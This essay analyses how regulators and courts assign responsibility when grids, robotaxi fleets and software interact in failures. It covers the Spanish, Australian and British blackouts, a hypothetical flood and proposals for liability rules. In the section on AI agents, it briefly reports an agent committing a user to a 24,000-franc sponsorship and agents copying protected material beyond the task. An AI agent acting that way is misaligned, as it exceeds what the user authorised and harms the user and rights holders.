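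There were also no cases over companies' failure to supply data. Corredor said that only Red Eléctrica, of the 67 companies asked, had agreed to let its data be published under its name. Some Spanish companies had not supplied the data the panel needed, so it had to write to the energy ministry and Red Eléctrica for help. Prieto said the CNMC could open cases over this, but would first have to prove that the missing records existed. A company that keeps poor records may therefore be less likely to face a case than one that keeps good records and withholds them.

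### Who should have noticed?

Corredor told the inquiry that Red Eléctrica "did not fail". She argued that the CNMC's charges against it were too vague to answer and that every company on the grid had its own duties. Ara reports that Endesa and Iberdrola blamed Red Eléctrica at a separate inquiry in Spain's Senate, saying it had planned badly and reacted too slowly.

Recorded phone calls have helped the generators' side in public, but some are weaker evidence than they seem. In one from 7 April 2025, three weeks before the blackout, a control centre in Seville told Red Eléctrica it had a "brutal" voltage problem, and Red Eléctrica replied that the whole of Spain was like that. But the caller was complaining about low voltage, and the grid collapsed because voltage was too high.

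The 2000 voltage rule required conventional plants to control voltage without payment. It allowed for a penalty, but nobody ever set one. Some companies asked for exemptions at the time but never received an answer, which Prieto treats as a refusal. According to Corredor, some generators have defended themselves by saying that they gained nothing by complying and lost nothing by failing to. This helps explain their conduct but is a weaker excuse for it, since a company can be bound by a duty without payment or penalty. Still, companies that had broken a rule for years without consequence could reasonably be surprised to face fines of up to €6 million.

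Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, and the CNMC, the regulator, each say that the other should have caught the breaches. Prieto, for the CNMC, said that the rule required the operator to report repeated breaches and that it never reported any. Corredor, for Red Eléctrica, answered that the operator uploads its data to a platform the CNMC can access, and that checking the data is the CNMC's job. The CNMC carries out about 1,500 inspections a year and chose to inspect other things. It found the pattern of breaches only after the blackout, when it asked for data on one day, then a month, then two years.

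The CNMC also has its own record to defend. In April, its president, Cani Fernández, told the economics committee of the Congreso de los Diputados (2026) that the old voltage rule was binding and the available tools had been sufficient. CNMC's *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) makes the same point while proposing many changes to the system. If the tools were sufficient, the blame falls on those who failed to use them rather than on the CNMC, which took five years to improve them.

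Fernández gave a history of that delay. The CNMC asked Red Eléctrica for a new scheme in June 2020, and the operator sent a first proposal in 2021. Generators objected that they lacked the equipment, so the CNMC ran a pilot project from 2022. It received a revised proposal in March 2024 and approved it in June 2025, two months after the blackout. Each step seems reasonable, and the CNMC had warned in 2021 that the reform would take time. But the CNMC cannot fine itself for the delay, and its energy department is investigating companies for a failure that an earlier reform might have made less likely. Either the CNMC's board or the energy ministry will decide the cases.

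### What companies and customers have paid so far

By early December 2026 the CNMC had only just set the amounts of its first proposed fines. They are for minor infractions, which carry a maximum fine of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). El Español reports that some serious cases could also be reclassified as minor. If all 63 serious cases were, their combined maximum would fall from €378 million to €37.8 million. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reported in October that the CNMC expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and is leaving Red Eléctrica's until last.

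Electricity customers are already paying for the grid's restart after the blackout. Spain's regulator, the CNMC, set the cost at €38.7 million and added it to their bills, according to Público's *La CNMC fija el coste de reposición posapagón en 38,7 millones* (2026). When consumer groups complained, the CNMC replied that it had no power to charge the state budget instead.

Customers also pay for the additional conventional plants that Red Eléctrica has run since the blackout to keep the voltage steady. Prieto said the cost of calling on plants for such technical reasons rose from €8.79 per megawatt-hour in 2024 to €20.96 in the first four months of 2026. The total price of power was still lower than a year earlier, because cheap renewable generation outweighed the extra cost.

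The CNMC has taken two other steps against Red Eléctrica, neither of which determines who caused the blackout. In one, it cut the bonus that the operator can earn for its work in 2025 by 84 per cent, as Leal (2026) also reported in *La CNMC recorta un 84% los incentivos a Red Eléctrica*. Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026) attributes the cut to poor forecasts and a sharp rise in the use of gas to stabilise the grid. If much of that gas was burned as a precaution after the blackout, the CNMC has partly penalised the operator for being careful.

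The other step was a reprimand of Red Eléctrica that became public in October 2026. It concerned how supply was restored, not why it failed (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). The CNMC called the recovery "swift and effective", but criticised the operator because nobody had ever tested the full restart procedure and some power stations in the plan were unavailable when needed. Other stations filled the gap, so this criticism did not depend on any harm.

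### Wind farms in South Australia

Australia has completed the process of assigning responsibility that Spain has begun. On 28 September 2016 a storm in South Australia brought down transmission lines and caused six voltage dips within two minutes. Many wind turbines had a protective setting that let them ride through only a fixed number of dips in that time, so nine wind farms cut their output by a combined 456 MW in less than seven seconds. Power surged in from neighbouring Victoria to fill the gap, and the line between the two states tripped. About 850,000 customers lost power.

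The Australian Energy Market Operator, which runs the grid, had not known about the limit on dips. It concluded in its 2017 final report that South Australia would have stayed connected to Victoria if the wind farms had not cut their output. Together, the settings were therefore a but-for cause of the blackout. It would have been harder to show that any one wind farm's settings caused it, because each owner could have argued that the cuts at the other wind farms would have overloaded the line anyway.

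In 2019 the Australian Energy Regulator sued the companies behind four groups of wind farms for running them with protection settings that the grid operator had not approved. The companies had committed this offence before the storm arrived, so the Federal Court could penalise them without finding that any one wind farm had caused the blackout. It ordered them to pay A$1 million for Snowtown, A$550,000 for Hornsdale, A$1.1 million for Clements Gap and A$3.5 million for AGL's Hallett wind farms.

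Causation still played some part in these cases. The regulator said publicly when it sued that the failures had contributed to the blackout, and Australian law requires courts setting a penalty to consider any loss the breach caused. But the penalties totalled A$6.15 million, only about A$7 for each customer who lost power, and none of it was compensation.

The first penalty came more than four years after the storm. By then the owners had long since changed the turbines' settings, and a 2018 rule change required new generators to stay connected through repeated disturbances. The court cases did not make the turbines safer, but they gave other owners a reason to tell the grid operator about their settings.

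### Lightning and stranded trains in Britain

On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Such strikes are routine, and the line was soon back in service. But the offshore wind farm Hornsea One lost 737 MW, and the gas-fired power station Little Barford lost 244 MW at almost the same time. Many small generators on local networks also disconnected. The grid operator held about 1,000 MW in reserve, enough to cover the largest single loss it expected. The combined loss was well above that, so automatic equipment cut off more than a million customers to stop the frequency from falling further.

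Ofgem, the energy regulator, announced within five months that the owners of Hornsea One and Little Barford had agreed to pay £4.5 million each because their plants had not stayed connected. Hornsea One initially lost three times as much power as Little Barford, although Little Barford's output fell further soon afterwards. The equal payments suggest that nobody tried to measure each plant's contribution precisely.

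UK Power Networks, a local network company, agreed to pay £1.5 million for reconnecting customers before the grid operator had told it to. The breach came after the blackout and cannot have caused it, but it mattered because adding demand too early could have brought the grid's frequency down again. All three payments were voluntary and went to a fund for charities that help energy customers, so most of the people who had lost power received nothing from them.

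Some of the worst disruption fell outside this settlement. About 60 electric trains in and around London shut down when the frequency dropped below 49 hertz, although the railway still had power. Siemens, which made the trains, had programmed them to shut down as a protective measure. Drivers could restart some of them, but on about half the software did not let drivers undo the shutdown, so a technician had to come with a laptop. The short dip in frequency therefore caused a long blockage, and passengers were stuck for hours. Neither Siemens nor the train operator paid into Ofgem's fund.

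The small generators did not pay either. Many had protection settings that disconnected them too readily after a distant fault, though some of those settings had met older rules. An industry programme later paid the owners to change them, whereas two large plants had been charged for disconnecting. Paying the owners probably fixed thousands of settings faster than thousands of individual cases would have, although the difference in treatment looks unfair.

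### California's deadlines for driverless fleets

Regulators would have struggled to name a rule that a queue of waiting cars in San Francisco had broken. On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, announced rules that make such a failure easier to punish (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The rules require companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. When local officials close off an emergency area, a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The state is phasing in some of the rules.

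Waymo would have broken the 30-second limit on 20 December 2025, when the dispatchers' 31 calls to its hotline lasted about five minutes on average, mostly on hold. Under the new rule, a regulator could penalise a slow answer without proving that it delayed an ambulance or working out how much of the traffic jam was due to traffic lights being out.

A company can meet the two-minute limit by sending the instruction, even if a stalled car receives it and cannot move. Cars inside the area must also leave, but the DMV gives no deadline for their departure. If they stay, the state may restrict or suspend the company's permit, depending on the circumstances. The DMV's summary mentions training and qualifications for remote staff but no minimum number of them, so a company could follow these rules closely and still have too few people to handle a citywide blackout.

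Police can now issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Previously they had no driver to ticket. The DMV can also limit a fleet's size, operating area and speed, and the weather in which it operates. Limiting fleet size could help most with a shortage of remote staff. In the invented fleet, each car beyond 400 added one to the number standing still during the blackout.

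The state's strongest action against Waymo, the November 2026 order to leave California's freeways, was about an "imminent hazard" in construction zones, not the blackout. But it shows another way regulators can act without deciding who caused an earlier harm, which is to restrict the cars because of what they might do next.

### What is lost when nobody has to prove causation

The table compares the four cases. The Spanish breaches are still allegations.

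| Case | Rule broken | Did the breach have to cause the failure? | Who paid | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | Duties to control voltage, stay connected and be available | No | Customers, €38.7 million for the restart; fines still to come | Renewable plants can now help control voltage |
| South Australia, 2016 | Approval of protection settings | No | Owners of four groups of wind farms, A$6.15 million | Turbine settings; a rule on repeated disturbances |
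| Great Britain, 2019 | Duties to stay connected and to wait before reconnecting customers | No | Two power stations and a network company, £10.5 million | Settings of small generators |
| California, 2025 | None established for the blackout | No, under the new rules | Nobody under the new rules, which came later | Deadlines for answering crews and clearing areas |

Regulators can prove a case more easily when they don't try to show that a breach caused the failure, because they can check facts such as a relay's setting or the timing of a phone call. These cases can still be slow. Britain finished within five months because the companies agreed to pay, but Australia took more than four years to impose its first penalty, and Spain was still proposing its first fines after 19 months.

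The better argument for this approach is deterrence. Suppose a power plant saves €100,000 a year by ignoring a voltage rule, and the fine is €6 million. Obeying the rule is cheaper if the yearly chance of being caught is more than one in 60. This holds even if the plant could never cause a blackout alone and its owner could defeat any lawsuit based on the but-for test.

But to deter violations, the regulator has to check for them before a disaster. If it checks only after a national blackout, and one happens every hundred years, the expected fine is €60,000 a year and breaking the rule is cheaper than complying. With a fine of €600,000, the maximum for a minor infraction in Spain, the chance of being caught would have to exceed one in six. Regulators in Spain and Australia discovered long-standing breaches only because of blackouts. They didn't have to prove causation, but they lost much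 of the deterrent effect by finding the breaches so late.

Companies may object that it is unfair to punish a breach that had no effect on the blackout, such as one by a Spanish plant that was switched off that day. The usual answer is that the law also punishes drunk drivers who get home safely, because they put others at risk. That answer works for a plant that often failed to control voltage when it was running, but less well if regulators start looking for breaches because of a disaster and then announce them as part of their response to it. The public will then think the companies were fined for causing the blackout, even if the CNMC writes that it had multiple causes.

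The larger gap is harm that occurs without anyone breaking a rule. Nobody was penalised for Spain's hand-operated reactors or Britain's stranded trains, and slow reform is not an offence. New rules can close such gaps one at a time, as California's 30-second limit on answering the phone does, but each rule tends to address the failure that prompted it. California's limit would not have helped the British passengers, because their trains needed a technician.

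Victims gain less from these cases than they might expect. A proven breach can help a lawsuit, but the customer still has to show that it caused the loss, and a Spanish company could quote the CNMC's own statement in its defence. Regulators could help by publishing separate findings on whether a company broke the rule and what would have happened if everyone had obeyed it. Spain's expert panel has already run simulations of what would have happened. If the CNMC had graded the generators' breaches by their joint effect, it might well have classed more of them as very serious.

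## Who answers for the interaction itself?

A regulator can punish a company for breaking a rule and a court can hold it liable for carelessness, but both need somebody who did something wrong. In the hardest case, every operator met its duties and the harm came from the way their systems combined. Real disasters usually involve some wrongdoing. Spain had relays whose settings broke the grid's rules, and Waymo's helpdesk may well have been too small. With an invented flood, we can leave the wrongdoing out.

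### Four systems in a flood

A river rises on a weekday evening. A grid controller cuts power to the low-lying part of a city before the water reaches a substation, as its safety plan requires, and the traffic signals on Mill Road go dark. A routing service removes the flooded streets from its map and sends most drivers along Mill Road, which is dry. The city orders forty robotaxis out of the flood zone. They also take Mill Road and treat each dark signal as a four-way stop. A dispatch program sends the nearest ambulance the same way, using travel times the routing service calculated before the power went off.

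The ambulance takes 22 minutes to reach a patient who needed help within 15, and the delay causes brain damage and $6 million in losses. Engineers who simulate the evening find that the ambulance would have arrived in time if the power had stayed on for ten more minutes, if the routing service had spread drivers over more roads, if the robotaxis had left earlier, or if the dispatch program had picked a more distant ambulance with a clear route. Each system is therefore a but-for cause of the injury. But every operator obeyed its rules, and a court finds that each took reasonable care, so the patient gets nothing under ordinary negligence law.

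If the grid controller had automatically warned the dispatch program about the power cut, the program would have chosen the other ambulance. Suppose the warning costs the grid company $40,000 a year to send and the dispatch program's maker $20,000 a year to use. If such an injury has a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year, the expected loss is $120,000 a year, twice the combined cost of the warning. Assume that every other fix costs more than $120,000. Neither company would have achieved anything by paying its share alone. A judge who applies Learned Hand's test to each company separately therefore finds neither careless, although together they omitted a precaution that was worth its cost.

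### Many hands and missing control

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described this kind of difficulty in government as the problem of many hands, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) extends the idea to large organisations and examines the usual excuses. Officials often plead that somebody else would have done the same in their place. Thompson replies that if this excuse works for one official, it works for all of them, and then nobody is responsible. Ignorance is a better excuse, but an executive can't use it if mistakes of that general kind were likely. Thompson concedes that the harm can still far exceed the sum of the individual faults. In the flood there are no individual faults, so they can't account for any of the $6 million in harm.

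In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias attributes the problem to machines that learn. People can fairly answer for a machine only if they control it, which requires being able to predict what it will do. One of his examples is a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting. The maker could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

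The same gap can open in the flood even if none of the systems learns, because each operator could predict its own machine but not all four together. This gap is easier to close than the one Matthias describes, because engineers can simulate four fixed rules in advance, whereas a machine that keeps learning may change after the test. Groups of AI agents have both problems. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates further agents, which copy protected material on a large scale. The user never asked for that, and no one can sue the software.

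In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees hold a person responsible for an outcome if the person can act on intentions, contributed to the outcome under the NESS test, and had an alternative that was less likely to contribute. In their example, two friends arrange to meet but forget to choose between two equally likely places, and they go to different ones. Neither had a better option, so neither is responsible for the missed meeting. Braham and van Hees call this a responsibility void.

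The flood case has a responsibility void if each operator reasonably believed that no other action was less likely to delay an ambulance. The friends' case has a void only because the story starts after they forgot to choose a place. Either of them could have called the other a day earlier. The grid company and the dispatch program's maker could also have talked before the flood, so a void on the night of the flood does not prove that nobody was responsible for the lack of a plan.

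Braham and van Hees call responsibility fragmented when people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. If a committee hires Ben over Alice, and both are theorists, a member who voted for Alice may share responsibility for hiring a theorist but not for hiring a man. Braham and van Hees also prove that a procedure can rule out both voids and fragmentation only if one participant can force any outcome. Amazon was close to that position in its 2025 outage, because it owned every part of the system that failed. A city would have to put its power, traffic, taxis and ambulances under one authority, which few residents would want. Braham and van Hees prefer to accept fragmentation, which means no longer looking for one party that answers for everything.

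### Blame for the nearest person

When no one is clearly responsible for a failure, people usually blame someone anyway. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, however little that person controlled. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone", absorbing blame to protect the technology's reputation much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

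Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water, when it had too little. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged filter. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

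In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Mukherjee and Chang report that prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors did charge the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver had been looking at a phone, so some of the blame was warranted, but it did not extend to the people who had designed a job that required watching a machine for hours while it worked correctly.

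In the flood, the most likely crumple zone is a human dispatcher who clicked "accept" on the program's choice of ambulance. Remote assistants for driverless cars are in a similar position, since there is a record for each stalled car of a person who answered late. More encouragingly, San Francisco's city supervisors questioned Waymo's managers rather than its assistants, perhaps because the company is the obvious target when a car has no driver.

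### Nobody responsible, or too many people?

Other philosophers deny that there is any gap. They point out that somebody put the robotaxis on the road, somebody connected the dispatch program to the routing service, and an official approved the grid company's safety plan. Kiener develops this reply into a theory in *AI and Responsibility*. Under this theory, people must answer for a harm, even if they were not at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that type.

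Kiener gives the example of a lorry driver who does nothing wrong but, through bad luck, runs over a child. If the driver shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him, the parents would have good reason to be outraged. He owes them an account of what happened and an acknowledgement of his part in it. By the same standard, all four operators in the flood and the officials who approved their rules must answer to the patient. Kiener therefore thinks that AI creates an abundance of responsibility.

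This is persuasive about explanations, but it does not settle who pays. Kiener separates the duty to answer from legal liability, and a company that shows it took due care can meet the duty to answer without owing any money. Kiener also admits that there may be too many people to hold responsible in practice, and that singling out a few of them would be arbitrary. One solution he suggests is for somebody to volunteer to take responsibility. That works best when the volunteer has little to lose, as when Waymo took "full responsibility" for communication gaps.

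However, choosing which blameless contributor to hold responsible need not be arbitrary if the choice depends on who can prevent the next injury. Most proposals for new rules use this criterion.

### Charging whoever can prevent it most cheaply

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued around 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Gabison and Xian explain that this reasoning would make providers of AI agents liable, because users often can't recognise a defect and couldn't repair it if they did. When many systems fail together, the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply is often a coordinator such as a grid operator, which sees more of the combined system than anyone else.

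If the grid company in the flood owes the $6 million, its expected cost is $120,000 a year. It then has a reason to spend $40,000 on sending warnings and to offer the dispatch program's maker the $20,000 needed to use them.

The best objection to holding the coordinator responsible is that everyone else has less reason to be careful. A plant owner, for example, has less reason to check a relay if the grid operator pays for the resulting blackout. Defenders can answer that the coordinator should be able to recover money from companies that break its rules, and to write new rules when it finds a dangerous combination. In the flood, no company broke a rule, but the power to write new ones would still help. A coordinator that is a monopoly may also pass the bill to its customers, as happened with the cost of Spain's restart. A court may also find the coordinator immune from suit, as the Texas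 Supreme Court found ERCOT.

Gabison and Xian worry that AI providers can't quantify the risk because they don't know how customers will use their agents. They expect providers and users to divide the risk by contract once the law makes clear who is liable. Contracts can divide the cost among companies, but the patient has no contract with any of them, so some rule must first make one of them pay.

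### Strict liability for the fleet

Another proposal is to make the company running a fleet pay for harm its cars cause even when it took reasonable care. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report to the European Commission by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, recommends this for technology that operates in public places and can typically cause significant harm. The report makes the "operator" liable, meaning whoever controls the risk and benefits from it. A company like Waymo both decides when to use its cars and continuously updates and supports them, but if two companies split these roles, the one with more control is liable.

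The European Parliament voted for a similar rule in 2020, with compensation capped at €2 million for a death or injury, but the proposal never became law. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, the Parliament's 2025 study, uses the heading "a great reversal" for its history of such efforts.

Strict liability affects how many cars a company chooses to run, a decision that negligence law mostly leaves alone. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that a company liable only for carelessness has no legal reason to limit how much it does, as long as it is careful. A strictly liable fleet operator pays for harm from every car it sends out, so it must consider whether the last hundred cars are worth having on the road in a storm. This helps when the number of cars is itself the danger, as it was for the invented fleet with a helpdesk of 60.

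One objection is that the robotaxis were only one of four causes, and that human drivers stuck in the same jam on Mill Road would owe nothing. Holding only the fleet strictly liable could also keep driverless cars off the road even where they are safer than human drivers. The expert group would reply that comparable risks deserve similar rules, which suggests making other operators strictly liable too. The fleet could then recover part of the $6 million from the grid company. Until that happens, the fleet pays for harm that other operators' systems helped cause, and the patient still has to prove that the cars contributed to the delay.

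### Linked products and lead agents

The expert group also proposed a rule for products that work together. Suppose a burglar alarm from one company runs on another company's smart-home hub and a third company's software platform. The alarm fails to alert the police, and nobody can tell which part went wrong. All three companies would be jointly liable if they cooperate by contract or in a similar way and the victim shows that at least one part caused the loss in a way that triggers liability. The group feared that companies would otherwise split a product into separate pieces to hide who had caused a failure. It also thought that cooperating companies are well placed to agree in advance how to share the cost.

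The rule as it stands would not help the patient. It covers a victim who knows that one of several products was at fault but not which one, and in the flood no product was at fault. The companies must also belong to what the group calls a "commercial and technological unit", which depends on joint marketing, how closely the parts interoperate and how specific their combination is. In the group's example, the company that supplies the home's internet connection usually falls outside the unit, because any provider would have worked. The dispatch program and the routing service might qualify, but the grid company and the fleet almost certainly would not.

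Legislators could extend the rule to failures without fault, but they would risk penalising the wrong conduct. The routing service would become liable because it shared its travel times, while the grid company, which shared nothing, would not. Companies might respond by making fewer connections between systems, including connections that carry warnings. Legislators could address this by defining the unit by foreseeable effects instead of contracts, but it would then be hard to say where the unit ends.

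For groups of AI agents, Srinivasan suggests that legislators could choose joint liability, liability divided according to fault, or a presumption that the developer of the lead agent bears primary responsibility. The lead agent is the one that receives the task and hands parts of it to others. Its developer would need records to rebut the presumption, so Srinivasan would require a log of every handoff, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Each agent would also need an identity that others can verify, because even a complete log is useless if nobody knows whose agent it describes. The American standards agency NIST made agent identity a research priority in February 2026.

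This proposal is appealing because it gives the developer who chooses the other agents a reason to choose well. Yao illustrates what a log can show with the case of a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A log of the exchange would show the step at which the agent went beyond its task.

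In the flood, no such step exists. If the dispatch program is the lead agent, its log shows a proper request to the routing service and a prompt answer based on data a few minutes old. Its developer could use the log to prove that it took care. The patient would then again get nothing, unless the law made the developer liable regardless of care. The developer could also object that it never chose the robotaxis or the grid controller, since no agent had called either of them. The log would still help whoever has to prevent the next delay, because it would show that a warning was missing.

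### Funds, and losses that strike together

Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that have no culprit. The expert group favoured compulsory insurance where harm is frequent or severe and operators are unlikely to be able to pay. It proposed compensation funds only for victims who are entitled to damages but can't collect them, so its fund would not compensate the patient. *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence* criticises the group for saying too little about how either idea fits the wider system. A fund could cover harm from the flood only if it paid victims without requiring anyone to be at fault.

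California has a fund that comes close. The state's courts can hold a power company liable for a wildfire its equipment starts even if the company was careful, and PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019 facing claims from such fires. That year the legislature created a fund of about $21 billion, half from the shareholders of three utilities and half from a charge on customers' bills. When a fire costs a utility more than about $1 billion, the fund pays the rest. The utility must repay the fund if regulators find that it acted unreasonably, but a cap limits the repayment unless the utility consciously disregarded safety.

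The fund deals reasonably well with the usual objection that a company has no reason to prevent losses somebody else covers. The company must pay the first billion dollars and may have to repay the fund, which preserves some incentive, although the cap on repayment weakens it. The fund's size is a harder problem. After the Eaton Fire near Los Angeles in January 2025, officials warned that claims from it could exhaust the fund, and in September the legislature agreed to add $18 billion. A fund for interacting machines would need the same kind of threshold and repayment rule, and a single event could empty it too.

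Private insurers struggle to cover such events because the claims arrive together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 operators, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $10 million claim in any year. The insurer expects ten claims a year, or $100 million. If the claims are independent, there will be more than 20 in a year less than once every 500 years, so $200 million is nearly always enough. Now suppose all 1,000 operators use the same software, which fails everywhere once a century. Claims still average $100 million a year, but they total $10 billion in the year the software fails. If that happens in the tenth year, the insurer will have collected only about a tenth of what it owes.

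Insurers respond by capping payments, excluding such events or leaving the market. The US government has sold flood insurance since 1968 largely because private companies would not. After the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, the insurance firm Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies had lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 per cent of it. Abraham and Sharkey argue that the availability of insurance should help determine how much liability for AI is reasonable. That is sensible, because a small company held liable for a loss no insurer will cover would go bankrupt without fully compensating the victim.

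America's nuclear industry has a partial solution. Each reactor's owner buys $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute up to about $150 million per reactor. This gives every owner a reason to care about safety at the others' reactors. A similar pool for grids, fleets and dispatch software would compensate the patient and give its members a reason to look for dangerous combinations of their systems, although it would struggle to cover the claims if a shared defect struck most members at once.

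### Rehearsing the disaster before licensing

The last proposal is to require public authorities to test the systems together before licensing them. Smith has called for emergency planning that includes developers, regulators and local officials, whom he describes as "some of the best informed and yet least empowered actors in this field". He adds that first responders in cities such as San Francisco already subsidise driverless cars by dealing with their failures, which is an argument for charging the companies for the tests.

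Thompson argues that an authority should name overseers who must monitor a structure and get its flaws repaired, instead of searching for the person who designed it. Bad structures are often the work of many people over decades. If the overseers neglect their duty, it will be clear whom to blame for the next disaster, even if many others contributed to it. Reid and colleagues give a reason for the overseers to be public bodies, since even voluntary groups of organisations can't close some gaps in coordination.

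Nuclear power also offers a precedent for joint testing. After Three Mile Island, federal regulators required an emergency exercise involving the plant, the state and local authorities before a new reactor could run at full power. The best objection to joint testing is that it gives each participant a veto, as happened at Shoreham, a finished plant on Long Island. New York State and Suffolk County refused to take part in emergency planning, and the plant never entered commercial service. In 1987, regulators responded by allowing a utility to rely on its own plan when local governments refuse to cooperate. A similar rule could stop a city from using a joint test to keep out robotaxis it dislikes for other reasons.

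Critics can also object that a rehearsal covers only the disasters somebody has imagined. But nothing in the flood is unusual, and an afternoon's simulation with the four sets of rules would probably have shown the ambulance driving into the jam on Mill Road. The authority would have to repeat the test as fleets grow and software changes. It would also need power over companies that hold no licence, such as the routing service. Thompson points out that overseers should be independent of the companies, but much of what they need to know comes from people who work there.

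### Who pays the patient?

The table applies each proposal to the flood. The last column shows who would have a reason to get the $60,000 warning installed.

| Proposal | Who pays the $6 million | Who gains a reason to install the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Present negligence law | Nobody; the patient bears it | Nobody |
| Liability for the cheapest preventer | The grid company | The grid company |
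| Strict liability for fleets | The robotaxi company | The robotaxi company, if it can persuade the other two |
| Joint liability for linked products | Nobody as proposed; the dispatch program's maker and the routing service if extended to cases without fault | Nobody as proposed; those two if extended |
| Presumption against the lead agent's developer | The dispatch program's maker, unless its log shows that it took care | The dispatch program's maker, though keeping a good log may be enough |
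| Compensation fund or compulsory insurance | The fund, and so everyone who pays into it; an insurer only if its customer is liable | Contributors, if their payments fall when they take precautions |
| Joint test before licensing | Nobody; the patient bears it if the test misses the danger | The authority, which can require it |

Several different parties would have reason to get the same warning installed if they had to pay for the harm. The robotaxi company can neither send nor receive the warning, but it would save $60,000 a year by paying the other two parties to do so. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that when bargaining is easy, the parties will reach the efficient result whichever of them is liable. On that view, choosing the best party to hold liable matters less than making sure that someone is liable.

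Four companies that know about the danger can bargain over it easily, but bargaining gets harder as systems multiply. Four systems form six pairs that might interfere with each other, and 40 systems form 780. No robotaxi company will negotiate over all of those pairs in case one of them delays an ambulance. A coordinator or a testing authority needs only 40 connections, one to each system.
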